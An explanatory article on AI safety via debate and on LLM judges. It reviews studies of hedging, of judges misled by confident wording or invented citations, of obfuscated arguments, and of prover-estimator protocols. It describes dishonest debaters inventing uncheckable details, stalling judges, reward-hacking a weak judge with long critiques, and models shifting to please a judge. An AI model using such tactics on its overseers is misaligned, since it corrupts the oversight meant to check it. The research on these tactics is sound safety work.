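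Part of the problem is finding words for a known probability. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) had nine models describe forecasts by choosing from seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase when shown the same forecast again, but their choices didn't reliably track the probability. Stating the probability in the prompt didn't solve this. Most of the models were small, though, so the largest current ones may do better.

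### How often models guess

An AI model can also answer "I don't know" instead of guessing. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, uses a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience to measure how often models guess. The firm takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and calculates the share on which it guessed.

In November 2026 this share was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October, Artificial Analysis had reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, but only 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. So current models can admit ignorance, but some of the strongest often don't.

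GPT-6.2 Astra also had the second-highest accuracy on the test, so frequent guessing doesn't mean that a model lacks knowledge. Suppose one model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another can answer only 50 and guesses on 4% of the rest. The first gives 84 answers, of which 24 are wrong. The second gives 52, of which 2 are wrong. Someone who counts right answers will prefer the first model, although 28% of its answers are wrong, compared with 4% for the second.

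### Uncertainty words and AI judges

Developers often use AI models to grade the answers of other models, so a bias against hedged answers could teach the graded models to sound sure. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested for this bias by adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" to answers without changing their content. The judges saw the correct answer and only had to decide whether the given answer matched it.

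GPT-4o accepted 93% of one set of correct answers in plain wording but only 74% when they contained hedges. The rate for a small model, Llama-3-8B, fell from 95% to 48%, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 87% to 89%. Most judges were also less favorable to answers with assertive phrases than to plainly worded ones.

Nine people who did the same task on a sample of 100 questions were right 87.3% of the time with plain answers and 87.0% with hedged ones. But they could also see the correct answer, so hedges might still affect someone who had to work out the truth.

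In another test, the AI judges had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. GPT-4o picked the right one 93% of the time when both were plainly worded, and 90% of the time when the right answer contained a hedge and the wrong one contained an assertive phrase. But three of the other four judges lost more accuracy to hedges here than in the first test. Llama-3-70B, for example, fell from 88.5% to 75.8%.

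Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, ran a similar test on more judges. They started with pairs of answers that people had already ranked, then rewrote the worse answer to sound more assertive and the better one to sound less so. In a separate test, they added specifics such as numbers and technical terms to the worse answer and took them out of the better one. These are the percentages of a judge's correct verdicts that became wrong:

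| Judge | Assertive wording | Added specifics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prometheus-7B (trained specially for judging) | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 1.7% |

Stronger general-purpose models, particularly those that reason before deciding, were much harder to mislead. Some of their remaining changes were probably noise. Across the 12 kinds of bias that Zhou and colleagues tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times.

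Newer judges handle confident wording even better, but other signs of authority can mislead them. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (October 2026), Yin, Wu and colleagues gave three models pairs of answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In one test, the wrong answers used phrases such as "It is definitively established that" and the right ones used phrases such as "It is possible that". In another, the wrong answers cited invented studies and institutions, and the right ones cited nothing.

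| Right answers chosen by | Wrong answer sounds sure | Wrong answer has invented citations | Invented citations, after a warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 71% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93% | 51% | 75% |

Both tests drew on the same collection of questions, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the judges' loss in the second one. The judges saw only the text of the answers, so they couldn't look up the citations. Warning them beforehand about fake authority recovered much of the loss. The high scores against confident wording may not carry over to harder questions, because a judge that can already answer the question has little need to rely on tone.

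Some AI judges seem to give higher ratings to answers with more hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a widely used dataset in which GPT-4V had rated answers about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 48% more hedges than the rejected ones. The most common hedges were forms of "suggest", as in a remark that heavy coats suggest cold weather. The word may introduce an extra observation as often as it expresses doubt, so GPT-4V could have been giving higher ratings for the added detail.

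### When admitting uncertainty pays

The ratings of the weight-guessing advisers give a rough idea of when a hedge costs a speaker credibility. When people learned the truth, sounding confident gained an accurate adviser 0.14 points and cost an inaccurate one 0.59. An adviser who expects to be found out after every mistake should therefore sound confident only if the chance of being right is above

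0.59 ÷ (0.14 + 0.59) = 0.81

Below that, admitting uncertainty earns more credibility than it costs.

When people learned nothing, confidence gained 0.34 points whether the adviser was right or wrong. Even an adviser who is always wrong will then gain from it on average, as long as the chance that people learn the truth is below

0.34 ÷ (0.34 + 0.59) = 0.37

When people had to give up a ticket to check an answer, those with confident advisers did so on only 13% of the photographs. These thresholds are approximate, because each adviser was right or wrong five times in a row and the gain of 0.14 could be due to chance. But they suggest that advisers can benefit from bluffing even when people can check their answers, if checking takes some effort.

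An honest speaker can often hedge without losing much credibility by choosing what to be confident about. For example, someone who isn't sure whether the owner banked the £600 can still say with complete confidence that Wednesday's bank statement will show whether it was deposited.

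## The argument that detail favours a dishonest debater

If an honest debater admits a doubt, the opponent can win by exploiting it. The judge may not be able to settle the matter alone, because this kind of debate is meant for questions that people can't answer or check without help.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* proposes a game in which two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, perhaps under the instruction to choose whoever "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and training makes both systems better at winning. After training, developers can use the opening answers without running the debate.

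Suppose a judge asks Alice and Bob where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each attacks the weakest point in the other's case instead of listing every consideration, so a short exchange can stand in for a much longer argument. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer.

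If lying really is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving, Christiano and Amodei support this hope with a proof about an idealised game. It shows that if the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick calculations can settle any problem in a very large class called PSPACE. They present the proof as an analogy, since no real debater or judge fits this description.

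In this proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so nobody has to lie. Most experiments instead assign the answers, so one debater has to defend a false one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, instructs each AI debater to defend an assigned statement and not to concede. Irving, Christiano and Amodei also assigned a liar in their first test, reasoning that if the honest side beats every liar, training would lead to honesty.

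This makes an average win rate hard to interpret. Suppose debaters assigned to lie win 30% of their debates. If every lie has a 30% chance of winning, a debater free to choose whether to lie will always tell the truth. But if lies are sure to win on 30% of the questions and sure to lose on the rest, a debater that can tell these questions apart will lie on the 30% where lies win.

### The argument in four premises

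The argument that debate favours detailed lies runs as follows:

1. Judges find coherent, detailed accounts more plausible.
2. A dishonest debater can invent any detail, while an honest one has to keep to what it knows.
3. The opponent's replies don't cancel the advantage that detail gives.
4. Training rewards whatever wins.

Training will therefore favour detailed falsehood.

If judges like detail, training will favour detailed accounts, which may be true or false. A dishonest debater gains an advantage only when the honest debater can't give an equally detailed true account. The argument is therefore strongest for questions where the honest debater doesn't know all the facts, such as what happened to £600 that nobody was watching.

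### Who can supply the detail

Experiments on the conjunction fallacy and on mock jurors support the first premise well, but in most of them no opponent replied. When two sides compete, as in the mock robbery trial, the effect of detail seems to depend on which side gives more of it.

An honest debater who has seen the facts can offer plenty of details that fit together, whereas a liar has to keep inventing details to cover the consequences of earlier ones. In one game, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal a single pixel. The honest player might say that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, and says that the photograph shows a dog playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. The honest player points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.

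The honest player usually won this game in informal play, but Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. This is easy for the honest player, but a human liar may struggle to invent details that fast. An AI model might be able to, so the second premise is probably more accurate for AI debaters than for people.

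One way to limit invention is to make debaters commit to a claim early. Irving, Christiano and Amodei tested this with a program that identified a handwritten digit from six pixels, which an honest player and a liar took turns revealing. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, and 74.4% when it didn't. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%. The judge was a simple image classifier, so these numbers can't be applied to people, but they suggest how much a liar gains from being able to adjust its story.

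Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes a stricter form of commitment called cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. The opponent can question the copy later, and the copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent has since attacked. A liar must either settle all the details of its story beforehand or risk contradicting itself. This stops a debater from improvising, though a fully worked-out false story could still go undetected.

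### Every detail is a target

Irving, Christiano and Amodei answer the third premise mainly with a rule that a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has given. In competitive debating between people, by contrast, a team loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. Under the one-flaw rule, a liar who invents five details gives the opponent five chances to win.

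To expose a false detail, the opponent has to recognise that it is false, demonstrate this to the judge, and have the judge treat the falsehood as decisive. If these steps have probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the opponent has a 0.2 chance of exposing any given detail, and all five details survive with a probability of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. If the probability of demonstrating the falsehood is only 0.05, the chance of exposing each detail falls to 0.02, and all five survive with a probability of 0.90.

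To see whether inventing details helps a liar, suppose that a bare false answer wins 40% of the time. With five invented details, the same answer loses if the opponent exposes any of them, and otherwise wins 70% of the time.

| Chance of exposing each detail | Chance that all five survive | Chance that the detailed lie wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.63 |

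Detail hurts a liar in the first row, makes almost no difference in the second, and helps considerably in the third. A liar who understands this will invent details the judge can't check, such as the bookkeeper's resentment of the owner.

The rule also depends on judges following it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei worry that a judge who has heard one moving argument and one weaker one may go on believing the first after the opponent shows that the second was misleading. Sometimes that would be reasonable. Disproving a claim that the bookkeeper owned an umbrella would leave the probability of theft at 0.30. Disproving the claim that the bookkeeper was behind with the rent would cut it to 0.025, because in the 1,000 shops the bookkeeper was up to date in 600 cases and took the money in only 15 of those. Under the rule, the accuser would lose the debate in both cases.

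For the same reason, the rule can punish an honest debater for a harmless slip. An account with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be right, has a 33% chance of containing at least one mistake. Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest that when a case rests on several pieces of uncertain evidence, debaters should state their confidence in each. An opponent could then attack a weak point only if the speaker had overstated their confidence in it. However, they caution that people often find arguments about probability hard to judge.

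### When there are too few turns

Even a false account that the opponent could refute may survive if refuting it takes too long. Kovařík and Carey (2019) analyse this with a simple model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*. The world consists of a long list of features, and the answer to the question depends on some of them. The debaters take turns revealing up to N features each. The judge then correctly works out the probabilities from the revealed features, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

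If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate reaches the right answer, because either debater can reveal all of them without the other's help. If it depends on N + 1, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

In one of their examples, a judge must decide whether five claims are all true. They are, but the judge initially gives each an even chance. With three turns, the honest debater can establish only three of the claims, and the opponent avoids mentioning the other two. The judge should then put the probability of all five at 0.25, so the false answer "no" wins. Here the honest debater is the one giving the detailed account, which the liar simply denies. The judge applies the conjunction rule correctly but reaches the wrong answer because the evidence is incomplete.

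A dishonest debater can also waste the other side's turns by raising a suspicious fact that has an innocent but unlikely explanation. For example, someone might have seen the bookkeeper with £600 in cash on Thursday evening. This looks damning until the honest debater explains that an uncle had just repaid a loan. Kovařík and Carey show that a single distraction may take several turns to explain away, and that a liar with enough of them can stall until the judge runs out of patience.

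Every statement in these examples is true. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about features because an opponent could point one out and the judge could test it. That is a fair simplification for checkable facts, but it excludes the invented details that the second premise is about. The model therefore shows that a dishonest debater can win by selecting and withholding facts, but not how much more they could gain from details that nobody can test.

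The model also implies that if the result changes a lot depending on who speaks last, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano found a harder problem when they tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, where both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the false step.

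They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes. A quick test can prove that it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without getting much closer to factoring the number. Nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater can keep dividing each range into smaller ones, and a judge who checks any one of them will almost certainly find no factor there.

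Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In those, the liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true otherwise. The liar asserts it, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After enough rounds, the liar has a collection of reasonable-sounding claims, a few of them false, that together imply almost anything.

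Suppose an argument has 100 steps and one is false. If the judge checks ten at random, there is a 90% chance that all ten will be sound. The honest debater can only say, "One of these is wrong, but I don't know which." This answer is true and well calibrated, but it makes the debater sound as if they have lost the argument.

Judges can't simply reject long arguments, since honest ones may be long too. Faced with a sound argument of 100 steps, a dishonest opponent can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Even a judge who is 99% sure of each step should give the whole argument a probability of only 0.37 if the steps are independent. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can establish only arguments that are short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to hold despite several flaws.

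This is the best support for the third premise. Under the one-flaw rule, detail is risky for a liar only if the opponent can identify the flaw.

### Putting probabilities on the other side's claims

A newer version of debate removes that requirement. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which first appeared in 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the two sides different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The estimator assigns a probability to each subclaim and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The two sides repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach something the judge can check directly.

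Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 0.9 is too low, and the judge then checks it, the prover gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. A prover who picks blindly gains, on average,

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

So the estimator can admit that it doesn't know where the flaw is without losing anything. The judge only has to decide whether one small claim at the end is true, not whether the whole story sounds right, so the story's coherence doesn't help the prover.

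Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a positive reward against any estimator if it can answer all its own subclaims correctly and its argument is stable. They also prove that, against a dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward low with limited extra computation, even if the argument is obfuscated and unstable. If the honest prover's conditions hold on nearly all questions, and training reaches the right equilibrium, the prover will answer nearly all of them correctly.

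Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a low ρ means a stable argument. Suppose that 8 out of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. At least 2 of the 8 would have to be wrong to change that, which gives a ρ of 4. A story that needs all 12 of its details to be true has a ρ of 12, since an error in any one of them makes it false. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as ρ rises.

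This protocol therefore disfavours long conjunctions, including true ones. An honest prover will lose if their only argument is fragile, as a mathematical proof that depends on every line might be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They suggest having debaters prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and using this kind of debate only for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

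The extra computation is a serious limitation, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2 to the power of 3q, where q is the number of subclaims at each stage. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee also concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

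Training real models to play this way may be harder than the proof suggests. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first complete trial with language models. They had carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but the incentives still went wrong, and they studied how.

### Counting every way an answer could be true

In ordinary debate, judges can also favour a detailed lie by comparing only the best story on each side. If the question is only whether the bookkeeper took the money, the judge should add up the probabilities of all the ways each answer could be true, but comparing two stories is easier.

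Suppose the 1,000 shops divide up like this:

| What happened to the money | Number of shops | Did the bookkeeper take it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bookkeeper took it, and all five details are true | 230 | Yes |
| The bookkeeper took it in some other way | 70 | Yes |
| The owner banked it and forgot | 200 | No |
| Someone miscounted the cash | 180 | No |
| A customer took it | 170 | No |
| Another employee took it | 150 | No |

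The detailed accusation is the most likely single story, true in 230 of the 1,000 shops, compared with 200 for the forgetful owner. A judge who compares only these two will blame the bookkeeper, who is innocent in 700 of the shops. This judge hasn't committed the conjunction fallacy and may have estimated both stories correctly. The mistake is to decide whether the bookkeeper is guilty by picking the likelier of two stories, instead of counting all the shops in which the bookkeeper is innocent.

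An honest debater can correct it by naming the other possibilities. Support theory predicts that this will make them seem more likely. It is also safe in a way that adding details to a single story is not. A claim that one of several things happened gains or keeps probability with each possibility added to it:

P(A or B) ≥ P(A), and P(A or B) ≥ P(B)

A list of possibilities can also still support the same answer after one of them is ruled out. If the accuser proves that nobody miscounted the cash, 820 shops remain, and the bookkeeper is innocent in 520 of them, so the answer is still "no", with a probability of 0.63. But the accuser's story is false if the honest debater disproves any one of its five details. A judge should therefore apply the one-flaw rule to what each debater has actually claimed. The honest debater has claimed only that at least one of the listed possibilities happened.

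Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe a related problem with chains of chance events. When a debater predicts how something will unfold, it can choose steps that each look reasonable but together form an extremely unlikely sequence. The opponent may find no step to object to. It could reply with an equally plausible sequence that ends differently, to show that neither settles the question. Irving et al. point out that a dishonest debater could use the same reply against a fair example, and they leave the problem open.

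### Being specific about what nobody knows

An honest debater who doesn't know what happened can still give details about the gap in their knowledge. If they say only "I'm not sure where the money went", the judge has nothing to check. They could instead say, "Three people had keys. Nobody counted the cash between Wednesday lunchtime and Friday evening. The owner went to the bank on Wednesday, and we haven't seen the statement." This answer is just as uncertain about the money, but the judge can check every sentence in it, and it explains why the accuser can't know either.

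Irving, Christiano and Amodei want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can argue successfully that the ignorance is justified. In their example, Alice claims that a game is too long to settle in 100 moves. The two debaters then play it, with Bob trying to win within that limit and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob succeeds, the question could be answered. If he fails, Alice has shown that her doubt was reasonable.

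In the missing money case, the accuser could produce the bank statement to rebut an opponent who admits not knowing what happened. Adding more details about the bookkeeper's debts would not supply the missing evidence.

If pleading ignorance wins too often, debaters will plead it about everything and debate will be useless. Developers would notice that, but they might miss the opposite failure. If no opponent can persuade the judge that a debater's confidence is unjustified, debaters will keep giving confident answers to questions that nobody can settle.

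### What training rewards

The fourth premise is almost true by definition, since the training signal is the judge's verdict. But developers decide how to turn verdicts into rewards, and a reward based only on winning or losing encourages overconfidence.

In an example from Barnes and Christiano, the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever put the higher probability on what turned out to be the case, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score each debater by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The overconfident debater then gains about 0.02 over its opponent when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false. On average it does worse:

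0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3 = −0.09

This works only if someone eventually finds out whether the claim was true, or at least reaches a judgment that deserves trust.

All-or-nothing rewards also encourage gambling. Irving, Christiano and Amodei compare a debater who is behind to a Go player who starts a large fight because losing by 30 points is no worse than losing by one. A debater with a weak case could gamble in a similar way by inventing a risky detail. The three researchers suggest that judges could give graded scores, which would penalise gambles that make the expected result worse.

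Training can also reward length itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker AI as the judge. Without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time.

How much this leads to false answers depends on the judge. Irving and Askell expect debate to amplify judges' strengths or weaknesses. Strong judges would reward debaters for pointing out bias and error, while weak ones would reward debaters for exploiting them. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two, but they don't know which side of it people are on.

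To find out, Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people play both debaters and the judge. The debaters should know more than the judge, the false answer should be plausible, and the judge should be able to check some of the facts. The debaters also need practice, because an honest debater who can beat a novice liar might still lose to an expert one.

In one informal trial, two debaters argued over a question in theoretical computer science before a judge with no background in it. The judge misunderstood the question and believed the dishonest debater. The honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next trial, a judge could ask questions throughout.

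## What tests with human and AI judges show

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring how often judges fall for detailed false accounts. The researchers gave people debates in which one side's arguments had a rhetorical advantage.

### Detective stories with one side rewritten

Liu and colleagues took four detective stories with known solutions and had AI models argue over who did it. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect readers had been most inclined to blame. Each debater spoke three times, first to set out some facts, then to make the accusation, and finally to reply to the other side. They could interpret the story's facts as they liked but could not invent any.

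The researchers then rewrote one side's accusation and reply in one of four ways. They made the arguments longer and added one more supporting reason, reordered information so that the judge would fix on an early impression, put in fallacies such as false dilemmas, or used professional-sounding jargon. They rewrote the true side in half of the altered debates and the false side in the other half. With the four originals, this made 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

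On average, the changes moved judgments 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (p = 0.002). For example, the debater who spoke first won 67% of the time when its own arguments were altered and 50% when its opponent's were. The 8.6 points are half of that gap, which is roughly what a debater gains over an unaltered debate.

| Change to one side's arguments | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% confidence interval |
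| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer, with one more supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Fixing on an early impression | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Professional-sounding jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single change had a statistically significant effect, and there was no evidence that any worked better than the others. The longer arguments are the most relevant to the effect of added detail, but some of their 11.1 points may be justified, because the extra reason came from the story and a judge should give it some weight.

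Two features of the design make the overall result hard to apply to real debates. First, the researchers left the other side's speeches unchanged, so its reply answered the original accusation and could not point out a new fallacy or dispute the extra reason. Second, Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the altered side and none away from it, and otherwise generated it again. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of changes that had already worked on an AI model, and a random rewrite would probably have a smaller effect. However, training also keeps whatever works on a judge, so a trained debater's arguments would be selected in a similar way.

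After giving their verdicts, people said whether either side had seemed biased. The 88 who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a rhetorical trick may protect people from it, but the gap could also arise because people who have just rejected an argument are quicker to call it biased.

On average, the judges did about as well as they would have by guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order was the same in every version of a given story. The culprit's accuser went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier.

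Of the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time. The rest, who looked at things like motive and opportunity, were right 46% of the time. A motive makes an accusation more coherent, but mystery writers tend to give several suspects a motive. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for speaking order, since the stories with the clearest physical evidence may also have been the easiest.

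### How much debate helps people

Liu and colleagues didn't ask people for a verdict before the debate, so their results can't show whether debate made anyone more accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that debates between strong models helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. More recent experiments have dropped the hidden text and relied on the debaters knowing more than the judge.

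*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, a study from October 2026, used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

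Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In consultancy, where people instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Only the first change was statistically significant. It's less certain that debate is better than consultancy, because the debate group started lower and had more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, and with so few people the final gap of 9 points could easily be due to chance.

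Each debater in these debates had to argue consistently and in line with the general belief behind its statement. The false side therefore had to fit its claim into a wider, coherent false account, and people still moved towards the truth on average. But the true side was defending an established fact and could draw on all the knowledge of a strong model. It had plenty of true details to offer and no particular reason to admit doubt.

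After the debate, 42% of the judges still chose the false statement. Grouping the judges and taking a majority vote raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%. Judges who were at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges, including both those who had only read a debate and those who went on to discuss it. Discussing the debate with other people didn't make judges any more accurate than they had been just after reading it.

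Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a clearer advantage for debate over consultancy. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks block the virus. The judges could question the AI systems, which had relevant sources to cite.

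| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Final accuracy was about 10 points higher with debate. Most of this increase came from people with mainstream views, and the 4.7-point gap among sceptics was not statistically significant.

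In 140 of the consultancy sessions, the judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge switched to the wrong answer in 51% of these sessions. Judges in debates also heard a case for the wrong answer, but only between 12% and 20% of those who started with the right answer gave it up, depending on how confident they had been. So judges were much less likely to be misled by a false case when an opponent answered it, at least when both sides could cite sources.

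Debate also improved the judges' calibration. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

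### Why AI judges gain less

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would probably use AI judges for most training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* also tested those, on the same debates:

| AI judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
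| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, were statistically significant. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, which left few errors for a debate to correct and many right answers that a false argument could change.

To make the AI judges more like the human ones, the researchers instructed them to hold either a true or a false belief about the general topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. But Claude Sonnet 4 moved further towards whatever it had been told to believe. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a model told to believe something may not respond to arguments as a mistaken person would.

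Adding more AI judges didn't reliably help either. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer during discussion 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels made up of different models, minority judges abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time but corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Copies of one model presumably share blind spots, so the same bad argument can mislead all of them.

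Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic agreed or disagreed and gave its reasons. Neither had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. Compared with a version without the critic, debate clearly helped in three of five pairings of debaters and judge and made no difference in the other two.

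In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's remarks as claims to check. The judge became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong solution. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less when it had a critic. It summarised the critic's objection as if it were evidence. This is the shop owner's mistake of counting details in the accuser's favour when nobody has checked them. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of the critic's advantage, the judge's checking and the models' general ability.

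### Arguing for what a model doesn't believe

A debater assigned to defend a false statement may wrongly believe it, so defending it isn't quite the same as lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) therefore measured what models believed before making them argue. They used moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, and kept 145 on which four models gave consistent answers even when the wording changed.

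All four models won more often when they defended the position they had chosen beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which usually chose the same side of a question regardless of who was arguing, and did so 84.5% of the time in debates where both sides spoke at once. If the judge shares the debaters' moral views, as models with similar training might, a model defending its own view would win more often even if it could defend the opposite view just as well.

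However, the models seemed to write better arguments against their own positions than for them. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's own position and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the argument against the model's position as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also cited more evidence and gave more examples. The models seem to have worked harder, or at least written more fully, when defending a position they didn't hold.

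This is what we would expect if dishonest debaters compensate with detail, although the detail didn't win them more debates. The researchers mention that human liars also sometimes tell longer, more elaborate stories. But the debates were about opinions, with no right answers, and the study didn't check whether the extra evidence was accurate.

Carro and colleagues also let the models choose a side after reading a description of the judge. They described a judge who would disagree with the model, such as a vindictive person when the model had put duty above revenge. The models then switched sides much more often than without a description. None of them had been trained for debate, so they tended to argue for what the judge wanted to hear even before any reward encouraged it.

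### Training debaters against an AI judge

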